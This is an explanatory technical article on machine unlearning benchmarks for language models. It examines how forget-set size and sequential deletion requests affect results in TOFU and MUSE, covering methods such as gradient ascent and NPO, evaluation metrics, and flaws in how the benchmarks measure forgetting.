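# Forget-Set Size and Sequential Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning Benchmarks

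## What do tests of forget-set size and repeated requests measure?

Machine unlearning modifies a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been in its training set. Researchers developed the idea for simple statistical models and image classifiers, and since about 2022 they have applied it to large language models. Unlearning benchmarks test several removal methods on the same model and data, then measure what the model has lost and what it has kept. Most do this once, but a smaller number also vary the amount of data to be removed or run a series of removals on the same model.

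### Why deleting the file is not enough

Deleting a document from a training archive does not change a model that has already learned from it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, in small steps that make the training text more probable as output. Every document affects the same parameters, so the model has no separate entry for a person or book that the developer could erase, and it may still reproduce the deleted text. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) cites the chatbot Iruda, which generated the home addresses and bank account numbers of real people in 2021.

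The sure way to remove the influence of training data from a model is to retrain from scratch without that data. The data to remove is the *forget set*, and the data to keep is the *retain set*. A model trained only on the retain set is the *retrained model*, and it is the reference for perfect unlearning because it was not trained on the forget set. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) state the goal of unlearning as finding the model whose output distribution is as close as possible to the retrained model's. *Utility* is how well a model still performs on everything outside the forget set.

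Unlearning should therefore leave a model able to answer some questions about the forget set partly right, as a retrained model can, because other data or guesswork supplies some of the words. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured this with ROUGE, a score from 0 to 1 for word overlap with the correct answer. On 400 forget-set questions about invented authors, the original model scored 0.908 and the retrained model 0.381. A score of 0 would be a sign of *over-unlearning*, which can itself be a privacy failure, since abnormally bad answers on one topic suggest that somebody asked for its removal.

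Retraining a large language model is rarely practical. Lu and colleagues cite a training cost of more than $100 million for GPT-4. An older technique, SISA, splits the training data into shards and retrains only on the shard that held the deleted item, but Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, judge even that too expensive at this scale. Developers therefore use *approximate* unlearning, which updates the existing model at a small fraction of the cost and aims to make it behave similarly to a retrained model rather than be identical to one.

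Benchmarks still need a retrained model to compare against, and they get one with little computation. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) and *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) fine-tune an existing model on new material, which means giving it a short further round of training. They then fine-tune another copy of the original model on the retain set only, as a substitute for full retraining. Jang and colleagues had no such copy and instead counted a passage as forgotten once the model reproduced it no better than text it had never seen.

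### How the common methods work

Write $F$ for the forget set, $R$ for the retain set, $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to text $y$ after prompt $x$, and $p_0$ for the same probability in the model before unlearning. Ordinary training raises $\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ on the training data. *Gradient ascent* (GA) runs this backwards on the forget set, by minimizing

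$$L_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim F}\,\log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

This loss has no lower bound, because the logarithm of the forgotten text's probability approaches minus infinity as that probability approaches zero. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show on a simple classifier that the updates do not shrink even after the classifier has stopped predicting the answer. GA's weakness is therefore that it can make the model collapse. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, it drove ROUGE to 0.000 on the forget set and to 0.001 on the retain set, where the retrained model scored 0.917.

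*Negative preference optimization* (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed as a repair, also lowers the probability of the forget set, but measures it against the starting model:

$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim F}\,\log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

The NPO loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the GA gradient multiplied by a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the forget text becomes less probable. The constant $\beta$ controls how fast the weight shrinks, and NPO becomes GA as $\beta$ approaches zero. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value in MUSE, an answer whose probability has dropped to one ten-billionth of its original value still receives about 18% of the GA gradient. A twenty-token answer reaches that point when the probability of each token falls to a little under a third of its original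 value. In a logistic-regression setting, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the starting model grows linearly with the number of steps under GA but only logarithmically under NPO. However, the NPO loss is still lowest when the forget text has zero probability, and minimizing it does not prevent the model from producing gibberish. In tests by Lu and colleagues, NPO without further protection cut retain-set ROUGE from 0.901 to 0.318.

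That further protection usually takes the form of a *retain regularizer*, a second term that the developer adds with some weight $\lambda$:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\mathrm{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\,L_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta).$$

One common choice is to go on training on the retain set in the ordinary way, with

$$L_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim R}\,\log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Combined with GA, this is "gradient difference" in TOFU, and MUSE marks it with the letters GDR. Its weakness is that it needs retain data similar to whatever the removal would otherwise damage. Ren and colleagues object that developers can hardly prepare such data when they don't know in advance what users will want deleted. Even with well-matched retain data, gradient difference reached a retain-set ROUGE of only 0.601 in the experiment by Lu and colleagues. That score comes from a paper that proposes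 a rival method, and results depend a good deal on the settings. Zhang and colleagues found that NPO with the same retain term kept most of the model's utility on a task of the same size.

The other regularizer penalizes change. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, to hold the model's predictions on retain data near those of the starting model:

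$$L_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim R}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Some papers swap the two arguments of the KL divergence, a version MUSE labels KLR. Its weakness is that the anchor model was trained on the forget set. On news articles, Lee and colleagues found that the KL versions of GA and NPO removed too little, leaving the forget set almost as easy to detect as before.

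None of these losses is guaranteed to remove the information from the parameters. Ren and colleagues review evidence that GA often suppresses an answer without erasing the underlying information, and that a little harmless fine-tuning afterwards can bring the answer back.

### Size and sequence as two curves

Privacy and copyright researchers were the first to study forget-set size and repeated requests because developers in those areas control neither how much data people withdraw nor when they ask. One author may demand the removal of a whole series of books, and where data-protection law allows 30 days for a reply, a developer cannot batch a new request with one that arrived 31 days earlier.

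Lee and colleagues give the formal definitions. Let $m$ be any measure of the unlearned model, such as its utility or its remaining knowledge of the forget set. For the size dimension, which MUSE calls *scalability*, the experimenter takes forget sets of increasing size $c$ and unlearns each in a single run from the same original model. If $f^{\,c}$ is the model produced for size $c$, the result is the curve of $m(f^{\,c})$ against $c$.

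For the sequence dimension, or *sustainability*, the forget data comes in portions $F_1, F_2, \ldots$ and each run starts from the output of the last:

$$f_k = U(f_{k-1}, F_k), \qquad f_0 = \text{the original model},$$

where $U$ is the unlearning method. The result is the curve of $m(f_k)$ against $k$. The models on a size curve are separate descendants of one healthy original. Those on a sequence curve are successive states of a single model, so a fault from request 2 is already present when request 3 begins. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) draws the consequence for theory: a guarantee that covers a single deletion is not enough for a long series of them.

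A *request* here is whatever the developer processes in one run, which may be one person's demand or many people's. *ICCU* (2026) assumes that updating a model for every individual demand is impractical and that developers will collect demands and handle them in periodic rounds. So $k$ counts runs, and a test with five requests could represent five people or five thousand.

If a method makes a fixed number of passes over the forget set, ten times the data also means ten times the updates. A curve of results against forget-set size then mixes the effect of removing more content with the effect of training for longer. TOFU builds in this link between size and training length by allowing compute to grow in proportion to the forget set.

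Tests of repeated requests must also define what the model should match after each request. Xu and colleagues define this cumulatively. After request $k$, the forget set is everything requested so far, the retain set is the remaining data, and the reference is a model retrained on the retain set. *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization* (2026) uses the same standard for image generators. Each point on a sequence curve therefore has its own retrained model.

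Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees*, dispute that the cumulative reference is the right standard when requests are independent of each other. That reference moves further from the original training set with every request, so methods with a provable guarantee must add more noise or computation each time. They propose comparing the model with the one that would have resulted had the latest group of records never been collected, with all earlier deletions carried out as they actually were. This bounds the noise and computation needed for each certificate. But the separate certificates do not combine into a guarantee relative to the cumulative reference, and the approach fails when one request triggers another, as when the members of an organization leave together. Damage from earlier deletions also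 appears in both models, so comparing them would not reveal it. Utility therefore needs a separate check, which the paper provides as a bound on lost performance.

### The same data in one run or five

TOFU contains 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. In their main experiments, Lu and colleagues removed 400 of these pairs at once. In further experiments, they removed the 400 in five rounds of 80, or removed 200 or 800 pairs at once. They can therefore use one dataset to plot results against forget-set size, at 200, 400 and 800 pairs, and against the number of requests, from 1 to 5.

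Removing all 400 pairs in one run is *joint* unlearning, and removing them in five successive runs is *sequential* unlearning, which many papers call continual or lifelong unlearning. Both routes cover the same data by the end, and both are compared with the same reference, a model trained on the other 3,600 pairs. They can also use the same amount of training. With five passes over the data in batches of 32, as in TOFU, each route takes about 63 updates in total, which the sequential route splits into five short runs. Any difference between the final models then comes from dividing the removal into separate requests.

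After the first of five sequential requests, 320 of the 400 pairs still belong to the retain set as Xu and colleagues define it. A retain regularizer may therefore reinforce pairs in round 1 that must be removed in round 4, which cannot happen in a joint run. Five requests can also arrive in 120 different orders. *ICCU* requires that the final behavior not depend on the order, but a single sequence curve cannot show whether a method meets this requirement.

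A third arrangement, *independent* unlearning, helps separate causes by unlearning each portion of 80 from a fresh copy of the original model, which gives five models. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares sequential unlearning with both independent and joint unlearning. The independent runs use the same request size as the sequential ones and differ only in the starting model. A joint run covers the same total data, so the only change is how the developer divides it.

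A developer who faces a stream of requests has some choice over which curve applies. Ren and colleagues describe the option of returning to the original model at every request and unlearning the whole accumulated set again. The developer then moves along the size curve instead of the sequence curve. In the example, this means runs of 80, 160, 240, 320 and 400 pairs, or 1,200 removals instead of 400. The option requires keeping both the original model and the data that people wanted deleted. *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization* excludes it because, in its setting, the developer discards each item once its request is complete.

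These definitions leave open whether joint or sequential forgetting does more harm. In an early comparison using models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, Jang and colleagues found that forgetting in successive chunks damaged general performance less than forgetting everything at once. However, they used larger batches for runs with more passages, so their joint and sequential runs differed in batch size as well as in how the data was divided.

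## What does TOFU show when the forget set grows?

TOFU has forget sets of three sizes, all drawn from its dataset of invented authors. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each author. Because the authors do not exist, a model can learn about them only from the benchmark's fine-tuning. An unguided prompt produced nearly identical authors, most of them born in the 1970s, with book titles full of "echoes" and "whispers". The researchers therefore specified each author's birthplace, gender, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and took title words from a catalog of real books. Fine-tuning on the 4,000 pairs raised Llama-2-7B's ROUGE score from 0.364 to 0.985.

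The forget sets cover 1%, 5% and 10% of the data, which is 2, 10 and 20 authors, or 40, 200 and 400 pairs. The aim is to remove everything about an author, not single facts. TOFU lets compute grow at most linearly with the size of the forget set, because a developer should be able to remove one person from a very large model with little compute. Maini and colleagues concede that this limit is perhaps not the best choice. It also means that the retain regularizer may use no more retain pairs than forget pairs in each pass.

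Each of these three tasks starts from the model fine-tuned on all 200 authors and ends after one unlearning run, so they do not form a sequence. The forget sets overlap, so running the tasks in turn would repeat some removals. To create a sequence, researchers instead split the data into disjoint portions, as in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

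### How TOFU scores a model

The basic measurement is the *truth ratio*, which compares the probability of wrong answers with that of the right one. For each question $q$, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the correct answer and five false answers $\hat a_1, \ldots, \hat a_5$ in the same form. For a question about an author's genre, the paraphrase names historical fiction and a false answer names romance. With $|a|$ for the number of tokens in an answer,

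$$R_{\text{truth}}(q) = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} p_\theta(\hat a_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{p_\theta(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

The exponents correct for answer length. The denominator uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data. A low ratio means the model favors the true answer.

*Forget quality* compares these ratios with those of the retrained model. The experimenter computes the ratio for the forget-set questions with both models and draws the two cumulative distributions, $F_U$ for the unlearned model and $F_R$ for the retrained one. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test takes the largest vertical gap between the curves,

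$$D = \sup_x \left| F_U(x) - F_R(x) \right|,$$

and converts it into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. That p-value is the forget quality. Researchers usually count a value above 0.05 as a pass. This reverses the ordinary use of a significance test, in which a low p-value is the interesting result. Here a model passes when the test fails to find a difference, so a weaker test is easier to pass.

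*Model utility* is the harmonic mean of nine scores. TOFU computes three measures (the probability of the correct answer, ROUGE, and the truth ratio rescaled so that higher is better) on each of three sets of questions, which cover the retained invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. A single very low score pulls the harmonic mean down sharply. For example, eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.01 give a utility of 0.08, although their ordinary average is 0.71.

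### The 2024 results

Maini and colleagues tested four methods on Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B: gradient ascent, gradient difference, gradient ascent with a KL regularizer, and training the model to reply that it does not know. With a 1% forget set, utility barely changed, but no method forgot well enough. Forget quality stayed below 0.001 on Phi-1.5 and never exceeded 0.01 on Llama-2-7B. Doubling the training on Phi-1.5 from five passes to ten did not raise any method's forget quality above 0.05.

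Utility fell sharply when the forget set was 5% or 10% of the data. Several models reached high forget quality at 5% but were no longer usable. Some produced gibberish after only two passes. When asked about one author's plans, a model began a plausible sentence and then repeated the word "running". The damage was worst on material similar to the forget set. When gradient difference removed 5% of the data from Llama-2-7B, ROUGE fell steeply on the retained invented authors, less on real authors, and hardly at all on world facts.

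The scores are out of date, since both models are old and later methods do much better. Utility is stable with a 1% forget set and collapses with larger ones, but this pattern can't be attributed to the amount removed alone, because two other quantities change along with it.

### The test gets stricter and the training gets longer

The first of these is the strictness of the KS test. With $n$ ratios from one model and $m$ from the other, the test reports a difference at the 5% level when

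$$D > 1.36\,\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}},$$

which becomes $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$ when the two samples are equal. A larger forget set supplies more questions, and with more questions the test can detect a smaller gap. The other is the number of updates, which rises in step with the forget set. The table gives both for TOFU's standard setting of five passes in batches of 32.

| Forget set | Pairs | Smallest gap that fails the test | Updates in five passes |
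|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0.30 | 6.25 |
| 5% | 200 | 0.14 | 31.25 |
| 10% | 400 | 0.10 | 62.5 |

Forget-set size has a large effect on the score. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (Block, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) approximates forget quality as $2\exp(-nD^2)$ for samples of equal size. With a gap $D$ of 0.2, this gives 0.40 at 40 pairs, 0.0007 at 200 and 0.0000002 at 400. A model could stay equally far from the retrained one at every size and still pass easily at 1% but fail badly at 10%.

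TOFU's own control measurements show the same thing. Before any unlearning, the fine-tuned Llama-2-7B has a forget quality of $5\times10^{-4}$ on the 1% set, $5\times10^{-15}$ on the 5% set and $10^{-19}$ on the 10% set. The score worsens as the set grows, but the gap implied by these p-values shrinks, from about 0.45 at 1% to 0.41 at 5% and between 0.33 and 0.38 at 10%. The range at 10% depends on whether the test used all 400 pairs or a sample of 300.

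A second control used a Llama-2-7B that had never seen any TOFU data. It scored 0.165 at 1%, 0.030 at 5% and 0.003 at 10%. Maini and colleagues present these as cases in which the model is indistinguishable from a retrained one under the test, but only the value at 1% is above 0.05. A model that has never seen the forgotten authors can therefore still fail at the larger sizes. One likely reason is that the retrained model has learned the dataset's style from the other authors.

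The loss of utility does not depend on the forget-quality test, so a stricter test cannot explain it, but the number of updates may. In the standard setting, a model at 1% has little opportunity to change because it receives only about six updates, and the learning rate is still warming up during the first pass. At 10% it receives ten times as many updates. Zhang and colleagues measured their models after every update at 1% and found that gradient ascent, with or without a retain term, reached its best forget quality at the sixth update and then deteriorated sharply. TOFU's five-pass run at 1% therefore stops at about the point where gradient ascent peaked in their experiment, while its runs at 5% and 10% continue far beyond it. Models also collapse at 1%, where the forget set has 40 pairs, if training continues.

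So the 2024 results do not establish that removing 20 authors is in itself more harmful than removing 2. A cleaner comparison would use the same number of updates for every model and score them all on the same questions. The forget sets overlap, which provides a set of shared questions. Maini and colleagues used shared forget questions to check the KS test, comparing the retrained models for the three splits with one another, and obtained p-values between 0.77 and 0.99. Scoring the unlearned models on shared questions would remove the difference in strictness without extra training.

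### From 10% to 90%

Zhang and colleagues extended the tests to much larger forget sets. They found that NPO did better than gradient ascent at every size up to 10%. At 1%, all three versions of NPO (alone, with a retain term and with a KL regularizer) came close to perfect forget quality. At 5%, only NPO methods had forget quality above 0.05. At 10%, NPO with a retain term was the only method that both exceeded 0.05 and kept most of the model's utility.

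Some of the older methods passed at 1% in these experiments, whereas none did in TOFU's. The two sets of runs are not directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues used the chat version of Llama-2-7B, trained for ten epochs instead of five, and plotted each method at its peak forget quality. Finding that peak requires a retrained model for comparison, which a developer handling a real request would not have.

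They then built forget sets of 20%, 30%, 50% and 90%. NPO with a retain term was the only method to pass at 20% and 30%. At 50%, its forget quality fell to about 0.001 with the standard weights, still well ahead of the others. Raising the retain term's weight to 5 at 50% and to 12 at 90% brought forget quality above 0.05 and utility above 0.55 in both cases. NPO with a retain term could therefore pass TOFU's test after removing 180 of the 200 authors, while earlier methods had struggled to remove 20.

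The changed weights affect how to read this curve. In tests at 10%, a heavier retain term raised utility throughout, while forget quality improved as the weight rose from 0 to 2, then fell as it rose to 5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives fluent wrong answers like those of a retrained model. The best balance evidently shifts with size, since the weights that worked at 50% and 90% were far above the standard value of 1. The result at 90% therefore shows performance with tuning at each size, not with one setting fixed across sizes.

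The test is equally strict at every forget-set size from 10% upwards. Above 10%, Zhang and colleagues still computed the truth ratio on the original 10% set, because only TOFU's published questions came with paraphrases and false answers. They also scored at most 300 pairs, so the smallest detectable gap is about 0.11 at each of these sizes. Forget quality at 90% is therefore based on a sample from only 20 of the 180 removed authors.

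The number of updates keeps growing, from 125 at 10% to 1,125 at 90% for ten passes, but the task also changes as the retain set shrinks. At 90%, the retain set is the same 400 pairs that TOFU uses to measure utility on the invented authors. If each forget pair comes with one random retain pair, as in TOFU's own runs, the model trains on every retained pair about nine times in each pass. Good utility is easier to maintain on 400 pairs than on thousands. The retrained model also differs, because it was trained on only 20 invented authors.

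### Results from 2025 and 2026

Forget quality still drops between 5% and 10% in newer work, which uses larger or more recent models and many more methods. Block and colleagues tested eleven methods on Llama 3.1 8B, with five runs each, and nine had lower forget quality at 10% than at 5%. Average forget quality fell from 0.793 to 0.185 for NPO, and from 0.745 to 0.536 for SimNPO, a variant that drops the comparison with the starting model. It fell from 0.914 to 0.671 for their own method, T3-Unlearning, which adjusts the model's output probabilities with a small classifier and doesn't change its parameters.

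Much of this decline comes from the larger number of questions in the test. In the first of the five runs, NPO scored 0.713 at 5% and 0.094 at 10%. Those p-values correspond to gaps of 0.070 and about 0.088, so the model did end up further from the retrained one at the larger size. But if the gap had stayed at 0.070, the score would still have dropped to about 0.28 because the test had 400 questions instead of 200. T3-Unlearning's score in the first run fell from 0.924 at 5% to 0.758 at 10%, even though its model came slightly closer to the retrained one, with the gap narrowing from 0.055 to 0.048.

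The utility figures have a different complication, because Block and colleagues tuned every method separately at each size and gave priority to forget quality. For NPO they chose 20 passes at 5% and 10 passes at 10%, both of which come to 125 updates, but the learning rate they chose was ten times higher at 10%. On their preferred utility measure, the harmonic mean of ROUGE on TOFU's three utility sets, NPO fell from 0.713 to 0.521. That loss could come from the larger forget set, the higher learning rate or both. For gradient ascent, by contrast, the learning rate chosen at 10% was so low that the model hardly changed. Its utility was 0.950, against 0.948 for the original model, and its forget quality was zero.

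Zare Zade and colleagues cover all three standard sizes and replace forget quality with a score that does not become stricter as the forget set grows. This score, *forget efficacy*, is the harmonic mean of five measures on the forget set, including low ROUGE, low probability of the correct answer and varied wording. They also add measures to TOFU's model utility, so their figures can be compared only with each other, not with the numbers above. The table gives some of their results in percent, all with ordinary training on retain data as the regularizer.

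| Method | Utility at 1% | 5% | 10% | Forget efficacy at 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 66.6 | 29.3 | 50.3 | 69.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 64.1 | 56.6 | 56.6 | 71.1 | 73.3 | 73.0 |
| Direct preference optimization | 75.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 42.9 | 77.2 | 74.3 |
| Entropy maximization | 72.5 | 75.0 | 73.4 | 75.0 | 70.2 | 46.0 |
| Attention smoothing | 76.8 | 73.6 | 73.8 | 82.2 | 77.6 | 78.7 |

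Direct preference optimization trains the model to prefer a reply such as "I don't know" to the true answer. It preserved utility at 1% but destroyed it at 5%. Entropy maximization, which makes the model uncertain about its next word, preserved utility at every size, but its forgetting weakened at 10%. The paper proposes attention smoothing, which trains the model to imitate a copy of itself whose attention (the mechanism that links each word to earlier ones) is less selective. Attention smoothing's scores changed little with size, and NPO's hardly changed between 5% and 10%.

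These results come from the paper that proposes the best-performing method. Forget efficacy also doesn't compare a model with a retrained one, so a method can raise its score by over-unlearning. Even so, the table suggests that a 10% forget set doesn't have to ruin a model. The drop that Maini and colleagues saw above 1% depends heavily on the method.

### What forget quality misses

Maini and colleagues point out that a model producing gibberish may pass the KS test, because it may give similar, very low probabilities to true and false answers and so have truth ratios like those of a retrained model. This happened in the runs by Block and colleagues, where a method that scrambles the model's internal representations of the forget set averaged a forget quality of 0.532 and a utility of 0.000 on the 5% forget set. TOFU relies on the utility score to catch such cases, as it did in these runs.

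Utility doesn't measure whether a model still knows the forgotten answers. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, unlearned the 1% set from Llama 3.1 8B with gradient ascent and found that forget quality improved by more than 15 orders of magnitude. It was still far below 0.05, but the improvement suggested progress. In the examples they print, however, the model still recited the original answers word for word. The truth ratio didn't reflect this because it is computed on a paraphrase of the answer, and unlearning had changed the paraphrase's probability while leaving the original wording highly probable. When they recomputed forget quality with the original answers, it dropped steeply, and it also dropped for the 10% set.

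The direction of that finding is more reliable than its size. Cho and colleagues report a p-value of about $10^{-31}$ for the 1% set, but two samples of 40 cannot give a p-value below about $10^{-23}$. Their calculation must therefore differ from TOFU's, and their values do not fit the thresholds above.

As a replacement they propose FADE, short for Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence, which needs no fixed reference answers. Both the unlearned model $p_\theta$ and the retrained model $p_r$ generate 100 answers to each question, and each model then assigns probabilities to the other's answers:

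$$\mathrm{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_r}\log\frac{p_r(y\mid x)}{p_\theta(y\mid x)} + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_r(y\mid x)}.$$

FADE is the sum of the KL divergences between two models in both directions. It is zero when the models behave identically and has no upper limit. Retrained models differ slightly from each other because of randomness in training, so Cho and colleagues used the FADE between models retrained with different random seeds as the realistic target.

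None of the five methods tested reached the target with a forget set of 1%, 5% or 10%. DPO and NPO often leveled off far from it, and gradient ascent and gradient difference moved further away as unlearning continued. For example, on a question about the profession of an invented author's father, three retrained models that had never seen the answer all gave "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" a high probability, with a negative log-likelihood between 0.9 and 1.9 (lower means more probable). The figure was 29.9 after NPO and 2,112 after gradient ascent. The unlearned models had lost the retrained models' ability to make plausible guesses.

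FADE is better than a p-value for comparing forget sets of different sizes, because adding questions makes the average more precise without pushing it up or down. It still requires a retrained model, so it can only be used in benchmarks. Researchers have also begun to use FADE on image generators. *TILDE* (2026), which removes concepts such as artistic styles, reports it alongside older measures.

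Block and colleagues keep the forget quality metric but object to model utility, which can rise above the original model's score without any improvement in what the model writes. With a 10% forget set, one method raised utility from 0.637 to 0.697 while its ROUGE-based score fell from 0.948 to 0.927. They therefore prefer the ROUGE-based score, which leaves out probabilities.

Forget quality can also vary widely with the random seed. The five runs of SimNPO at 10%, identical except for the seed, scored 0.967, 0.003, 0.641, 0.700 and 0.367. Anyone who ran only the second would have reported a clear failure. Some papers do rely on one run. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026), for example, reports a single run on the 10% set, starting from a standard public copy of the fine-tuned model, and takes its comparison figures from earlier work.

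Repeating the unlearning step may not be enough either. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, separate the variation due to the starting model, $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$, from the variation due to the unlearning run, $\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}$. With $I$ separately trained starting models and $J$ unlearning runs from each, the variance of the average result is

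$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right).$$

Increasing $J$ does not change the first term, so a hundred runs from one starting model can still give an unrepresentative result. The main evidence comes from image classifiers, with 75 starting models and ten unlearning runs from each. Results for most methods varied more with the starting model than with the unlearning run. A smaller experiment on TOFU indicated that language models have the same problem. Using more starting models is practical at this scale, since fine-tuning a new one from Llama-3.2-1B took about ten minutes. The problem is serious for size curves because SimNPO's average forget quality differed by 0.21 between the 5% and 10% forget sets, while its five runs at 10% spanned 0.96.

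## What do MUSE's scalability and sustainability tests show?

MUSE uses real news articles and novels, whereas TOFU uses invented authors. It also tests sequential requests, which TOFU's overlapping splits do not. Lee and colleagues concluded from MUSE that existing methods perform poorly when removals are larger or are made in a series. They based this on two short experiments that measured only utility, and a later experiment on the same articles had a different result.

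### Six criteria and two corpora

Three of the six criteria cover what the owner of the data would want. For *verbatim memorization*, the experimenter gives the model the opening of a forget-set passage and scores its continuation against the real one with ROUGE. *Knowledge memorization* applies the same score to the model's answers to questions about the forget set. *Privacy leakage* asks whether an outsider could detect that the model had trained on the forget set. It uses a membership inference attack, which guesses from the probabilities a model gives to a text whether the text was in the training data. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the attack separates the forget set from similar *holdout* texts that the model never saw, and 0.5 means random guessing. The leakage score compares the unlearned model with the retrained one:

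$$\mathrm{PrivLeak} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}(f_{\text{unlearn}}) - \mathrm{AUC}(f_{\text{retrain}})}{\mathrm{AUC}(f_{\text{retrain}})}.$$

A large negative score means the method removed too little, and a large positive one means over-unlearning. MUSE accepts scores between −5% and 5%.

The other three criteria, utility, scalability and sustainability, cover what the developer would want. MUSE measures utility as the ROUGE score of the model's answers to questions about the retain set. It has no separate metric for scalability or sustainability, so the experimenter chooses which score to track.

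Both the size test and the sequence test use only the News corpus, which consists of BBC articles collected after August 2023. Lee and colleagues divided these articles at random into forget, retain and holdout sets. The base model, Llama-2-7B, came out before the articles, so it learned them only from five passes of fine-tuning. In the Books corpus, the forget set is text from the Harry Potter novels and the retain set is pages from a fan wiki about them.

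The MUSE paper gives conflicting token counts. One table puts the Books forget set at 3.3 million tokens and three others put it at 1.1 million, while the News forget set is 0.8 million in most places and 3.3 million in one. The 3.3 million figure is probably the size of an enlarged News set, and 0.8 million is a quarter of it. *Unilogit* (2025), which proposes another unlearning method, supports this reading because it reports 3,554 passages in the News forget set and unlearns 889 of them. If the Books forget set has 1.1 million tokens, it is about 7 times the size of TOFU. The MUSE paper's claim of 22 times matches only the 3.3 million figure.

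### How the two tests run

MUSE runs both tests on six methods: GA and NPO, each used alone, with ordinary training on retain data, or with a KL regularizer. The learning rate is constant at $10^{-5}$ and the batch size is 32. The scalability test adds articles from the same source to make forget sets of four sizes, from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens. The sustainability test splits the 3.3 million tokens into four disjoint folds of about 0.8 million each and unlearns them one after another.

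The scalability and sustainability tests cover the same data at their smallest and largest sizes. One fold in the sustainability test is as large as the smallest forget set in the scalability test, and by the fourth request the model has processed the same 3.3 million tokens that the largest single run removes at once. MUSE therefore lets readers compare joint and sequential unlearning, although the paper discusses the two curves separately.

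Under the paper's stopping rule, a single run ends after the first pass over the forget set that leaves the model's utility below the retrained model's, or after the tenth pass if none does. The table gives the scores from single runs on News, in percent. For memorization, the target is the retrained model's score, not zero.

| Model | Passes | Verbatim memorization | Knowledge memorization | Privacy leakage | Utility |
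|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | – | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| GA | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| GA with retain training | 7 | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| GA with KL | 10 | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1 | 44.8 |
| NPO | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| NPO with retain training | 10 | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
| NPO with KL | 10 | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |

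GA came closest to the accepted range for privacy leakage, at 5.2%, but only by destroying the model.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the stated rule. The original model's utility is only 0.2 points above the retrained model's, so almost any damage should end a run. Yet three methods ran for all ten passes and finished 10 to 15 points below the threshold of 55.0. Under the rule, each must have stayed at or above the threshold for nine passes and then fallen that far below it in the tenth. On Books, the original model starts below the retrained one, at 66.9 against 74.5, so a run should end after one pass unless unlearning first raises utility, but the KL versions of GA and NPO ran for five and four passes.

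The rule is even harder to apply to a sequence of requests. A model that has lost utility in request 1 is already below the threshold when request 2 begins, so each later request would get a single pass. MUSE does not specify whether later requests get one pass or ten. With batches of 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens, as in MUSE's timing measurements, one pass over a fold takes about 12 updates and ten passes take about 122, so four requests could take anywhere from about 50 updates to almost 500.

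### What the curves show

Lee and colleagues published the results as two graphs of utility, with no table of values. In the size test, utility declined as the forget set grew and was lowest at 3.3 million tokens. In the sequence test, utility tended to fall markedly as requests accumulated. They concluded that current methods are not ready to handle successive requests.

The direction of both trends is plausible, but neither has a clear cause. In the size test, larger forget sets get more training, as they do in TOFU. One pass takes about 12 updates at the smallest size and about 50 at the largest. The stopping rule checks utility only once per pass, so a run on the largest set also goes through about four times as many updates before it can be stopped. This interval matters a great deal for GA and NPO without a regularizer, which lost all their utility within one pass in the main News test.

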